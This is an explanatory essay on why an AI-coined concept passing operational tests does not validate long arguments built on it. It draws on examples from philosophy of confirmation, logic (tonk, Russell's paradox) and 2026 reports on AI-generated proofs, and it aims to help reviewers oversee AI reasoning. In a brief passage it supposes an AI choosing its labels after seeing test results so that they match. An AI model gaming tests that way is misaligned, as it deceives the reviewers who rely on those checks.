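# Why a concept that passes its tests does not validate reasoning built on it

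## The question: from a tested concept to a long argument

AI systems that work on hard problems can introduce new concepts, such as a new class of numbers or a new way of grouping chess positions. People who have never learned such a concept can still test it by checking whether predictions made with it are correct, whether it gives the right answer in cases where the answer is known, and whether a determined search turns up a failure. Suppose the concept passes, and the AI then produces a long argument that uses it throughout. Somebody has to decide whether to believe the conclusion. The test results are good evidence about the concept but much weaker evidence about the argument, because an argument can go wrong in places that no test of the concept touched.

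The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system, must decide whether to trust an argument without having learned the concept in it. This kind of ignorance is common and often harmless. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some seventy years although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Clinical trials measured the drug's effects on patients, and those effects are all a patient needs from it. The situation would be different if someone took a theory of how metformin works, checked it against a few known responses, and then used it to derive, over two hundred pages, a treatment for another disease. A patient receiving that treatment would be relying on the two hundred pages of reasoning, but the checks would have tested only the theory's forecasts for metformin.

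### Three tests that need no theory

An operational test checks a concept using what anyone can observe or compute without learning the theory behind it. One small arithmetic example is enough to show the three tests that matter here.

The formula n² + n + 41, where n is a whole number, gives 41 at n = 0, 43 at n = 1 and 47 at n = 2. All three are prime, meaning that each is divisible only by 1 and itself. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler published a close variant of the formula. Suppose an AI calls any number the formula produces an "Euler value" and tells its reviewers that Euler values are prime. Because the formula is easy to analyse, suppose also that the reviewers can divide but know no algebra.

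In a prediction test, the reviewer uses the concept to forecast a case nobody has checked, then checks it. At n = 30 the formula gives 971, so the forecast is that 971 is prime. The reviewer divides 971 by each of the eleven primes up to 31, which is enough because any larger factor would have to pair with a smaller one. Every division leaves a remainder, so the forecast is right.

A special case is one whose answer the reviewer already knew. Here the reviewer can check the answers against any table of primes. The Euler values below 100 are 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, 71, 83 and 97, and all eight are in the table. This is slightly weaker evidence than the prediction, since whoever devised the concept may have had the same table.

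A reviewer looking for a counterexample tries to factor the value at n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. All forty values from n = 0 to n = 39 are prime. The reviewer might well stop there and record, truthfully, that a systematic search found no counterexample. But the next value, at n = 40, is a counterexample, because it is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

Someone who knew the algebra would not have needed the search. Since n² + n equals n × (n + 1), the formula gives 40 × 41 + 41 at n = 40, which is 41 × 41. At n = 41 it gives 41 × 43. The result is also divisible by 41 at every later multiple of 41 and at the number just before it, so there are infinitely many failures. They are still easy to miss, because n = 42 and n = 43 give primes again, and a reviewer who happened to sample those two would have recorded two more passes. The tested range is the set of cases from which the reviewers drew their tests, here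 the numbers from 0 to 39.

### The four premises

Nobody would build much on Euler values. But put a richer concept in their place, and let a chain of reasoning follow, that is, an argument in steps where each step rests on earlier steps or on stated premises. A reviewer who accepts the conclusion on the strength of the tests has in effect accepted this:

1. The concept passed its tests.
2. So what the concept permits one to infer is correct.
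3. Every step that uses the concept is correct.
4. Every use of the concept lies within the tested range.

Therefore the conclusion holds.

If anything, the list is too short, because it leaves out the steps that do not use the concept and the assumptions the argument starts from. Even so, the tests bear directly only on premise 1, which reports their results. Each of the other premises can be false even though the concept passed all forty tests.

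Premise 2 concerns the permission to infer, which is what one may conclude after finding that a concept applies. The reviewers of Euler values tested only the inference from a number's being an Euler value to its being prime. If the AI's argument also runs the other way, and treats any prime above 40 as an Euler value, it will seem to work at first, because 41, 43, 47 and 53 all fit. But the formula never produces the next prime, 59. None of the reviewers' tests could have caught this error, since they all started from an Euler value.

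A step can also be wrong when nothing is wrong with the concept. Suppose the argument contains the line "these two numbers are Euler values, so both are prime, so their sum is prime", and the numbers are 53 and 61. Both are prime and well inside the tested range, but their sum, 114, is not prime. The reviewers would not find this mistake by testing more Euler values, because the mistake is about sums.

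Premise 4 fails as soon as the argument uses the formula with n = 40. It is also awkward to check, because the test record supplies only the range. Someone has to read the argument and list every place where it uses the concept, along with the case involved, so that the reviewer can compare those cases with the range.

The tests are still worth running because they take little effort, and a failure would refute premise 1 and usually defeat the argument too. Passing also gives premise 2 some indirect support, since a concept that has forecast well in forty cases is more likely to be reliable than one nobody has tried. How much more likely depends on how the reviewers chose the forty cases.

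### Why reviewers stop at the tests

Testing the forecast about 971 took eleven divisions. Learning a new concept well enough to follow an argument in it takes a different kind of effort, and mathematicians faced that work on a large scale after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 papers on 372 open problems in early October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the computing cost of an average result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. According to the headline of Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release.

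The headline is a guess, but it is easy to see why checking could take years. One 62-page paper is about whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote, so a reader who wants to be sure of the first paper has to learn three. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof in the mathematics of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists is withholding the proof from everyone else until it is convinced that the proof is correct.

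Within days of the October release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 more that needed repairs, a rate they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. Signal Desk attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error. That is a failure of premise 3, and sound concepts would not have prevented it.

Reviewers could once also use the quality of the writing as a shortcut. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "AI has broken that signal," he said, and its arguments "will always look convincing", whether right or wrong. Operational tests, such as checking whether 971 is prime, appeal partly because their results do not depend on how well anybody writes.

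It would help if reviewers could at least grade the concept itself, as mathematics, before they read the argument, but they have no agreed way to do that. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a project that gives AI systems problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. It states that there are no concrete proposals yet for experiments to measure whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks.

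Trusting without understanding has worked well in chess. As Carter observes, players trust the best chess programs because the programs are unquestionably stronger, even when their choices make no sense to a human. This trust is reasonable because the programs have a record of choosing winning moves, and players rely on them only for moves. A reviewer who trusts a long argument in the same way is relying on reasoning that games have not tested.

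### Meeting unfamiliar concepts

The most careful study of people learning a machine's concepts also comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The paper defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who can then use it to solve a task. To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two.

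The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then chose the full program's move in positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only the concepts that the researchers could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, and removed 27.1% of the remainder. Both filters are computations that someone can run without knowing what a concept is about.

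In the last stage of the study, four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. These figures are rough because each player was given only 36 to 48 puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

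In one position, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move by Black, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters several moves later, in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stands better because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. With another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed one afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

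So some of the world's strongest players, in a game with fixed rules, partly learned concepts from AlphaZero. The study scored whether a player picked AlphaZero's move in a new position, which is close to a prediction test. It did not test how well the same players would have judged a long chain of reasoning that relied partly on the concept.

Mathematicians faced such a chain in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, and the resulting paper was 166 pages long. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems.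 Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Later that month, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) noted that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had read the paper in full.

Mathematicians nonetheless believed the result, because OpenAI had also published a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. That check is far stronger than the three operational tests because it covers premise 3. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the 166-page written paper, so the program never checked the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the theorem is probably true, Hindustan Times reports.

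It is hard to tell from cases like this how much of the difficulty comes from new concepts and how much from the way AI arranges old ones. Arrangement alone accounts for some of it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had AI models prove the propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, whose vocabulary is more than two thousand years old, and compared which earlier propositions each proof cited. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones, and they were more likely to diverge from the human proof when the proposition was more complex. Taking part in the work doesn't guarantee understanding either. Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November, conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their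 hardest problems faster than they can*.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* predicts that proofs will become too alien and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because training rewards proofs that the proof checker accepts and gives no reward for readability. AI safety researchers have raised a similar possibility for arguments that a new AI system is safe to deploy. These arguments may one day rest on concepts foreign to human thought, and no proof checker can settle them.

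## What a passed test confirms

A reviewer who never intends to learn a concept might decide that it consists only of its tests, which would leave nothing else to learn. The physicist Percy Bridgman held a similar view about science in general, and the objections to it help show the limits of what an operational test can settle.

### Defining a concept by its tests

Bridgman studied matter under pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nothing could measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), this problem and the shock of Einstein's relativity led him to answer in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length is whatever one finds by measuring it, so length measured by ruler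 and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts.

The doctrine, later called operationalism, attracted many physicists and psychologists, but most philosophers came to reject it. One reason is that it makes it impossible to ask whether a test is any good. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. If that is all hunger means, a sick rat that refuses food after a day without any is very hungry by definition. Anyone who thinks the measure is wrong about this rat must mean something more by "hunger". The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out more generally that a method which defines a concept is automatically a valid measure of it. Bridgman later conceded that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

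Physicists also use good concepts that no instrument measures directly, such as the wave function of quantum mechanics. When Bridgman complained that general relativity had drifted too far from measurement, Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need an operational test for every assertion. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that having a separate concept for every method of measurement would leave science with endless disconnected concepts, whereas scientists want concepts connected by laws.

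An operational test can settle whether a concept applies in a given case, as dividing 971 by the eleven primes up to 31 settles whether it is prime. But the test does not settle what else follows once the concept applies, and a long argument depends on those further inferences. Nor does it settle whether anything new follows about the old subject matter (if nothing does, logicians call the concept a conservative extension). So the reviewer has to treat the tests as evidence about these consequences and work out which ones that evidence supports.

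### Evidence for a hypothesis and for its consequences

If tests support a concept and a conclusion follows from that concept, it seems natural to infer that the tests also support the conclusion. Hempel made this inference a rule in 1945, calling it the special consequence condition. Under this condition, as *Hempel's logic of confirmation* (Huber, 2007) words it, evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms anything the hypothesis logically implies. The rule looks undeniable because anything a true hypothesis implies is also true.

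If "confirm" means "make more probable", evidence can confirm a hypothesis without confirming everything that follows from it. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack of 52. The probability that it is the ace of hearts is 1/52. A glimpse then reveals that the card is red, which leaves 26 possibilities and doubles that probability to 1/26. If the card is the ace of hearts, it is an ace. But the probability that it is an ace was 4/52 before the glimpse and is 2/26 afterwards, and both equal 1/13.

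Evidence can even support a hypothesis and count against something it implies. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found an example in an imaginary chess tournament, which *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* sets out with all its numbers. Ten players have equal chances of winning:

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 3 women |

When news arrives that a woman has won, the probability that the winner comes from out of town rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and so does the probability that the winner is a senior. Yet the probability that the winner is one or the other falls from 7/10 to 3/5, because the three women from out of town are also the three who are seniors. Evidence can also support two claims that cannot both be true. In an example from *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, learning that a card is red makes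 it more probable that the card is a heart and more probable that it is a diamond, though no card is both. An argument that draws on two well-supported consequences of a concept may need both to be true, and evidence for each does not establish that.

Huber explains that Carnap traced the problem to two meanings of "confirm". Confirming a hypothesis can mean leaving it probable, say above one half, or only making it more probable than it was. Hempel's rule is correct for claims about how probable something is, since a consequence is always at least as probable as whatever implies it. The rule fails for claims about whether evidence has made something more probable. A positive result for a very rare disease can raise the probability of that disease many times over and still leave it low, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out. Passed tests likewise show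 only that a concept has become more probable. To conclude that it is probably right, a reviewer must also say how probable it was beforehand, and nobody has much basis for a figure when an AI has just coined the concept.

A reviewer cannot keep Hempel's rule, even as a rough guide, while also letting correct predictions count in a theory's favour. That practice amounts to a reverse rule, on which evidence for a claim is also evidence for any hypothesis that implies the claim. Suppose we discover that 971 is prime. By the reverse rule, this is evidence for "971 is prime and the moon is blue". By Hempel's rule, it is then evidence that the moon is blue. Hempel recognised that using both kinds of rule would let anything confirm anything, and he dropped the reverse one. A reviewer who relies on prediction tests wants to keep a version of the reverse rule, and so has to give up the assumption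 that support for a concept automatically extends to its consequences.

Gemes proves in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation* that the failure is general. Any evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis without making it certain also lowers the probability of something the hypothesis implies, namely the statement "either the evidence is false or the hypothesis is true". This statement is false only if the evidence is true and the hypothesis is false. It becomes less probable because learning the evidence rules out cases in which the statement is true but none in which it is false.

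Gemes does not count such an artificial consequence as part of what a hypothesis says, and few people would object to leaving it out. He proposes that evidence really confirms a hypothesis only when it raises the probability of every genuine part of it. By that standard, learning that a card is red does not really confirm that it is the ace of hearts, because "ace" is a genuine part of that hypothesis and is no more probable than before. Most people probably mean real confirmation when they say that tests support a theory. But it is much harder to establish than a rise in the theory's probability, because someone has to identify the genuine parts and consider each one.

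Evidence for a general claim can even count against the next case. Suppose a company reports higher revenue. That is some evidence that every company in its industry did well, but it may lower the probability that a particular competitor did, since the first company may have taken the competitor's customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Hempel's rule. It is more worrying than the card example because inferring the next case from a general claim is about the most ordinary use of a tested concept.

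### Who gets the credit for a success

A short formula explains much of this. Write P(e) for the probability of a result before anyone has checked it, and P(h | e) for the probability of a hypothesis once the result is known. When the hypothesis implies the result,

P(h | e) = P(h) / P(e).

Learning that a card is red doubles the probability that it is the ace of hearts, because we divide that probability by 1/2, the probability of drawing a red card. A less expected result has a lower probability, so dividing by it increases the hypothesis's probability more. But the divisor is the same for every hypothesis that implies the result, whatever else the hypothesis claims.

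A test result that supports a hypothesis can also support that hypothesis joined to an unrelated claim. This is the problem of irrelevant conjunction, which has long troubled theories of confirmation, as Crupi and Tentori (2010) note in *Irrelevant Conjunction*. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% probability and implies a result that had a 50% chance of occurring. When the result occurs, the hypothesis rises to 40%. Now join the hypothesis to an unrelated claim that has a 50% chance of being true. The probability of the combination also doubles, from 10% to 20%, although the unrelated claim alone stays at 50%.

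This is tolerable for most purposes, because one can attribute the combination's ten-point gain entirely to the original hypothesis, which gained twenty. But doing so requires somebody to separate the part that made the prediction from the part added to it. A physicist can usually do this for a familiar theory. A reviewer who has not learned the concept sees only a name and a list of successes. If an AI defined Euler values as a set of numbers that are all prime and that include every prime above 40, all forty tests would raise the probability of the whole definition for a reviewer who had not noticed that 59 was missing. The long argument might then use only the claim that the set includes every prime above 40.

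A passed test also supports assumptions that are not part of the concept. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. They kept the law, rejected the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune close to where the revised calculation put it. Mercury strayed from its calculated path too, and some astronomers proposed another hidden planet, but there was none and the law was at fault. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a hypothesis in an advanced science rarely implies anything observable without other assumptions. The Duhem problem is that a failed prediction refutes the hypothesis and its accompanying assumptions as a whole, without showing which part is wrong. A successful prediction likewise supports them as a whole, without showing which parts deserve the support.

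Someone who may choose the assumptions freely can make a hypothesis predict almost any result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the assumption "if the hypothesis is true, this result will occur" is always enough. Duhem did not conclude that every choice of assumptions is acceptable. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought light consisted of particles could adjust their assumptions to fit each new success of the wave theory, but both sides could see that these adjustments were repairs to the particle theory.

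Tests of an AI's concept often rely on the AI's own labelling, and that assumption needs checking. Suppose an AI groups certain chess positions together and predicts that White wins from them, and reviewers check by having a strong chess program play the positions out. If only the AI can tell which positions belong to the group, the results test the concept and the labels together, and an AI that saw the results first could choose labels to match. Making the AI fix its labels before the games begin prevents this and takes almost no extra work. Reviewers still would not know what the concept is, or whether the AI applies it in the same way in the argument.

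### Rivals that pass the same tests

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same record of success, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Since both imply all the results so far, by the formula above each result multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the green hypothesis is a thousand times more probable than the grue hypothesis after a million emeralds, it was already a thousand times more probable before the first.

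People are right to prefer "green", but it is hard to say why. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that evidence supports only claims about natural kinds, which would rule out "grue" if it is an unnatural concept. But the date built into "grue" does not prove that it is unnatural, because natural kinds can also change abruptly. Water, for example, behaves one way above 0 degrees Celsius and another way below.

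The Euler values are prime up to n = 39, but the value at n = 40 is not. A reviewer who had seen only the first forty results, without the algebra that explains the switch, would have had no reason to expect it. The hypothesis that the values stop being prime at exactly n = 40 would have looked as contrived as "grue", and any sensible reviewer would have rejected it in favor of the false hypothesis that every Euler value is prime. People's sense of which concepts are natural comes from long experience with human concepts, and it may be a poor guide to a concept that no human has learned.

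A test at n = 40 would have distinguished the two hypotheses. Thinking of the rival hypothesis is the hard part, because only someone who has it in mind knows which case to check.

### Validating the use of a test

Psychologists faced a practical version of these problems in the 1950s. They wanted to measure things like anxiety and intelligence, which can't be measured directly, and they had seen that operational definitions only hid the question of whether a test measured what it should. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by its place in a network of expected relations. Scores on an anxiety test, for instance, should rise before an examination and agree with other signs of anxiety, but they should not track vocabulary. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the scores as a measure of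 the intended thing. If an expected relation fails, either the test or the theory behind the network may be wrong, which is the Duhem problem again. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that one validates a principle for making inferences from a test.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed this into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down the inferences that lead from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence for each. For example, a college that uses an algebra test to place students assumes that the marking is right, that the questions represent algebra in general, that skill on the test carries over to coursework, and that students with high scores do better if they skip the introductory class. The college could have excellent evidence for the marking and none that high scorers do better by skipping the class. Kane's approach therefore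 evaluates each use of a score rather than the test itself, because a score that is valid for one use may be worthless for another.

The same goes for a concept that has passed its tests. The first forty Euler values could serve as examples of primes in a classroom. They would be useless as the secret primes in an encryption system, because an attacker would need to try only forty numbers. Testing whether they are prime would not reveal that defect.

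AI developers face this problem with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability they meant to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine the claims people make from the results. Those benchmarks were meant to measure abilities with familiar names, such as reasoning and safety, and tests of an unfamiliar concept are unlikely to do better.

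### The argument from success

A scientist might fairly object that this argument proves too much. Nobody has had a logical guarantee against grue, yet people still use physical theories to build bridges and satellites, and they trust those theories because of their results. General relativity implies that a massive body such as the Sun deflects light, and two expeditions that the astronomer Arthur Eddington organised observed the effect during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* records that the result surprised physicists, who took it as a significant confirmation. It is not obvious why an AI's concept should meet a higher standard than Einstein's theory did.

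The objection is a good one, and probability theory supports much of it. By the formula above, a result that had one chance in ten of occurring multiplies the probability of any hypothesis that implies it by ten. Varied test cases give stronger evidence for the same reason. Finding a gene in both tigers and elephants supports the hypothesis that all mammals carry it more than finding it in both tigers and lions, because such different animals were less likely to share it anyway. Many philosophers also give more weight to facts that the inventor of a theory did not use in building it. On one reading of the history, Einstein did not need Mercury's motion to construct general relativity, so the theory's prediction of that motion could have been wrong. A reviewer can apply this to an AI's concept by testing improbable predictions on dissimilar cases that the AI did not have when it formed the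 concept.

A calculation with made-up starting figures shows how much such tests can confirm. Suppose a reviewer gives a new concept a 10% chance of being right everywhere, a 5% chance of being right throughout the tested range but wrong somewhere beyond it, and an 85% chance of being wrong even within that range. Suppose also that a concept that is wrong within the range has a 50% chance of passing each test by luck, independently of the other tests.

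| The concept is | Before testing | After 10 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 10% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Right only within the tested range | 5% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Wrong within the range too | 85% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |

Ten passes nearly rule out the possibility that the concept is wrong within the range. Three passes would do about as well if a wrong concept had only one chance in ten of passing each test. Further tests from the same range add almost nothing. They can't raise the probability that the concept is right everywhere above two thirds, because a concept that is right only within the range would pass them all too, which keeps the odds between the two possibilities at two to one. Passing a single test from outside the range would raise that probability to about 80% if a concept that is right only within the range would fail it half the time.

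The ceiling does not depend on the exact starting figures, because passing the tests does not make the concept more probable relative to a rival that agrees with it on every test. The figures themselves are arbitrary, and another reviewer could defend very different ones. It is also difficult to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which are never really a matter of chance.

A case that fits a hypothesis does not always support it. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, retell an example by the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose there are either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,001 ravens, of which 1,000 are black and one is white, and a million other birds in either case. Someone picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. That fits "all ravens are black", but it is evidence against it, because picking a black raven is about ten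 times more likely in the world with the white raven, where there are more ravens to pick. So reviewers need to know how the test cases were chosen before they can say whether a pass counts for or against a hypothesis.

If a conclusion follows from a concept alone, it is at least as probable as the concept, so high confidence in the concept justifies high confidence in the conclusion. But someone must still establish that the conclusion follows, and long arguments also depend on other premises. If an argument needs ten premises and each is 95% probable, the probability that all ten are true may be as low as 50%.

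Past success can also be evidence that the reasoning is done correctly, which is perhaps the best point in the objection's favor. Physicists tested general relativity by deriving predictions from it, so each success was also some evidence that they could carry out such derivations correctly. An AI whose long arguments had repeatedly led to surprising results that turned out to be right would deserve the same kind of trust for similar arguments. The forty tests of Euler values provide very little basis for such trust, since each involved putting a number into a formula and dividing.

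## Concepts as permissions to infer

To use a concept in an argument, one first establishes that it applies to something, then draws a conclusion from the fact that it applies. For example, a chemist might establish from a coin's density that it is copper, then conclude that it will melt at about 1,083 degrees Celsius. The philosopher Robert Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, calls the grounds for the first step the circumstances of application and the conclusions drawn in the second the consequences of application. On his view, anyone who uses a concept endorses the inference from its circumstances to its consequences.

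Operational tests are strongest on the first move. Testing a prediction checks only a consequence that somebody thought of and could observe, and a long argument may rely on dozens of others. In an extreme case from logic, both moves look harmless, but together they can be used to prove anything.

### A word that proves everything

Many logicians think that rules of inference give the whole meaning of a word like "and". Anyone who has established p and established q may assert "p and q". Anyone who has established "p and q" may conclude p and may also conclude q. These rules seem to give all the meaning that "and" needs in logic.

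In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior asked what would stop somebody from introducing a new word in the same way. His word was "tonk", and it had two rules:

- From p, infer "p tonk q".
- From "p tonk q", infer q.

Restall (2007), in *Proof Theory and Meaning*, sets out what follows. If p is "971 is prime" and q is "1,681 is prime", the proof has three lines:

1. 971 is prime. (Division by the primes up to 31 shows this.)
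2. 971 is prime tonk 1,681 is prime. (This follows from line 1 by the first rule.)
3. 1,681 is prime. (This follows from line 2 by the second rule.)

Line 3 is false, since 1,681 is 41 × 41. The same proof works with any two sentences, so tonk lets us infer any conclusion from any premise.

Each of tonk's rules would pass review on its own. The first is a correct rule for "or", because p implies "p or q", and the second is a correct rule for "and". But using one after the other lets us derive any conclusion. Romero Rodríguez notes that this requires only one further assumption, that valid steps can be chained together. Every long argument relies on that assumption.

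J. T. Stevenson replied to Prior that tonk has no possible truth table. The first rule requires "p tonk q" to be true whenever p is true, and the second requires it to be false whenever q is false, so it would have to be both true and false when p is true and q is false. This is correct, but it gives up the idea that rules alone supply the meaning. It would also be little help with most of the concepts an AI might coin, because they don't have truth tables.

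Nuel Belnap's 1962 reply does not use truth tables. Belnap pointed out that people who introduce a new word already have views about what follows from what, such as that "971 is prime" does not imply "1,681 is prime". Tonk's rules permit that inference, so people have to give up either the view or the word, and it should clearly be the word. Belnap therefore required that a new word add no new inferences among statements that do not contain it.

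He suggested a second, less essential requirement, that the rules allow only one use for the word. Suppose the only rule for "plonk" is that from B one may infer "A plonk B". This rule is harmless, but both "A or B" and "if A then B", as logicians read it, satisfy it, and they mean different things. Two reviewers could therefore both approve of "plonk" while having different concepts in mind.

Nearly everyone thinks tonk refutes the view that any set of rules can give a word a meaning, but *Talking with Tonkers* argues that it doesn't. Either way, a reviewer has to keep tonk out of the argument to avoid the false conclusion that 1,681 is prime.

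### A slur with an inference built in

Tonk is an invented word that nobody uses by accident. In 1973 the philosopher Michael Dummett gave a more realistic example, "Boche", an old slur for a German. On Dummett's account, speakers apply it to anyone of German nationality and infer that the person is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans.

Suppose a reviewer tests this concept by checking passports and finds that the speakers call all Germans, and only Germans, Boche. The concept passes every test, but the results are no evidence about cruelty. Yet someone who reasons with the word can go from "Bach was German" to "Bach was a Boche" and then to "Bach was prone to cruelty", a conclusion that no longer contains the slur.

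The flaw in "Boche" is harder to notice than the flaw in tonk because it yields one kind of falsehood rather than every falsehood at once. The word lets people infer that Germans are cruel without stating it as a premise that a critic could ask them to support. Philosophers disagree about whether slurs work like this, and some hold that a slur expresses contempt without permitting any inference. But a new technical term certainly can carry such an inference. People who see what "Boche" permits can understand the word and still refuse to use it, whereas a reviewer who has not learned an AI's concept may never discover that it permits a bad inference.

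### Conservative extension

Logicians have made Belnap's main requirement exact. If we add a new term, and the rules or axioms that govern it, to a language L that has a system of proof, such as ordinary arithmetic, we get a larger language L+. The addition is a conservative extension if every statement of L that can be proved in L+ could already be proved in L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions pairs this with a second criterion, eliminability, which requires that every statement of L+ can be proved in L+ to be equivalent to some statement of L.

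An ordinary explicit definition meets both criteria. Say that a number is G when it is greater than 3 and less than 10. The longer phrase can replace "G" wherever it occurs, and the definition only shortens proofs. Quine, in *Truth by Convention* (1936), called a definition a "license for rewriting theory" rather than a premise.

Euler values also have an explicit definition. A number m is an Euler value if m = n² + n + 41 for some whole number n. This definition adds nothing to arithmetic. But the AI in the example also told its reviewers that Euler values are prime, which is a separate claim about numbers. If the reviewers accept that claim as an axiom, they can prove that 1,681 is prime, so the axiom is not conservative. The forty tests were evidence for the axiom, which is false, and the definition needed no evidence. Having the AI separate a concept's definition from its claims about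 the concept helps reviewers a lot, because they can then direct their tests at the claims.

Some apparent explicit definitions fail the criteria. Suppose an AI says that x is G when x is greater than y and less than 10, but leaves y unspecified. Taking y to be 4 makes 5 a G, and taking y to be 6 makes it not a G, which is a contradiction. A program can catch an unspecified variable, but checking that a name refers to exactly one thing can require a mathematical proof. For example, anyone who writes "let N be the largest prime" must prove that exactly one such number exists, which is impossible because there is no largest prime.

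Whether an addition is conservative also depends on the system one adds it to. Restall shows that even "and" can fail to be conservative. Some very strict logics prohibit inferring q from p and q taken together, because p plays no part in the inference. Adding the usual rules for "and" permits this inference, since one can combine p and q into "p and q" and then extract q. So a concept that was safe under one field's assumptions may need a fresh check when someone uses it in another field.

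Reviewers who know a concept only through its tests, or through properties that the AI has postulated, have none of these guarantees. They cannot replace the term with a longer phrase that defines it. The postulated properties may imply something false about familiar things or contradict one another.

### A law that worked until someone asked about collections

The most famous case of contradictory properties concerns Gottlob Frege, a German logician who set out to derive arithmetic from logic alone. The first volume of his system, published in 1893, included an axiom called Basic Law V. It governed extensions, which are roughly the collections of things that concepts apply to. Under this law, two concepts have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things. For example, "moon of the Earth" and "body beyond the Earth that people have walked on" have the same extension, since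 each applies only to the Moon. Anyone could test the law on thousands of everyday concepts and get the right answer every time.

In June 1902, while Frege's second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction. We can call a collection ordinary if it is not a member of itself. The collection of prime numbers is ordinary, because it is not a prime number. Basic Law V gives every concept a collection containing exactly the things the concept applies to, so there is a collection r of all the ordinary collections. If r is a member of itself, then it is ordinary, as all the members of r are, and so it is not a member of itself. If r is not a member of itself, then it is ordinary and so is a member of r, which is also a contradiction.

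A contradiction, like tonk, allows one to infer any statement. From "r is a member of r" one may infer "r is a member of r or 1,681 is prime". Since r is also not a member of r, one may then infer "1,681 is prime".

Russell's argument counts in favor of operational tests, because it is itself a short, successful search for a counterexample. But the search needed a concept built from the notion of a collection, and nobody would have found one by sampling more concepts like "moon of the Earth". Nine years passed before Russell wrote to Frege, even though Frege had always thought this law less obvious than his others.

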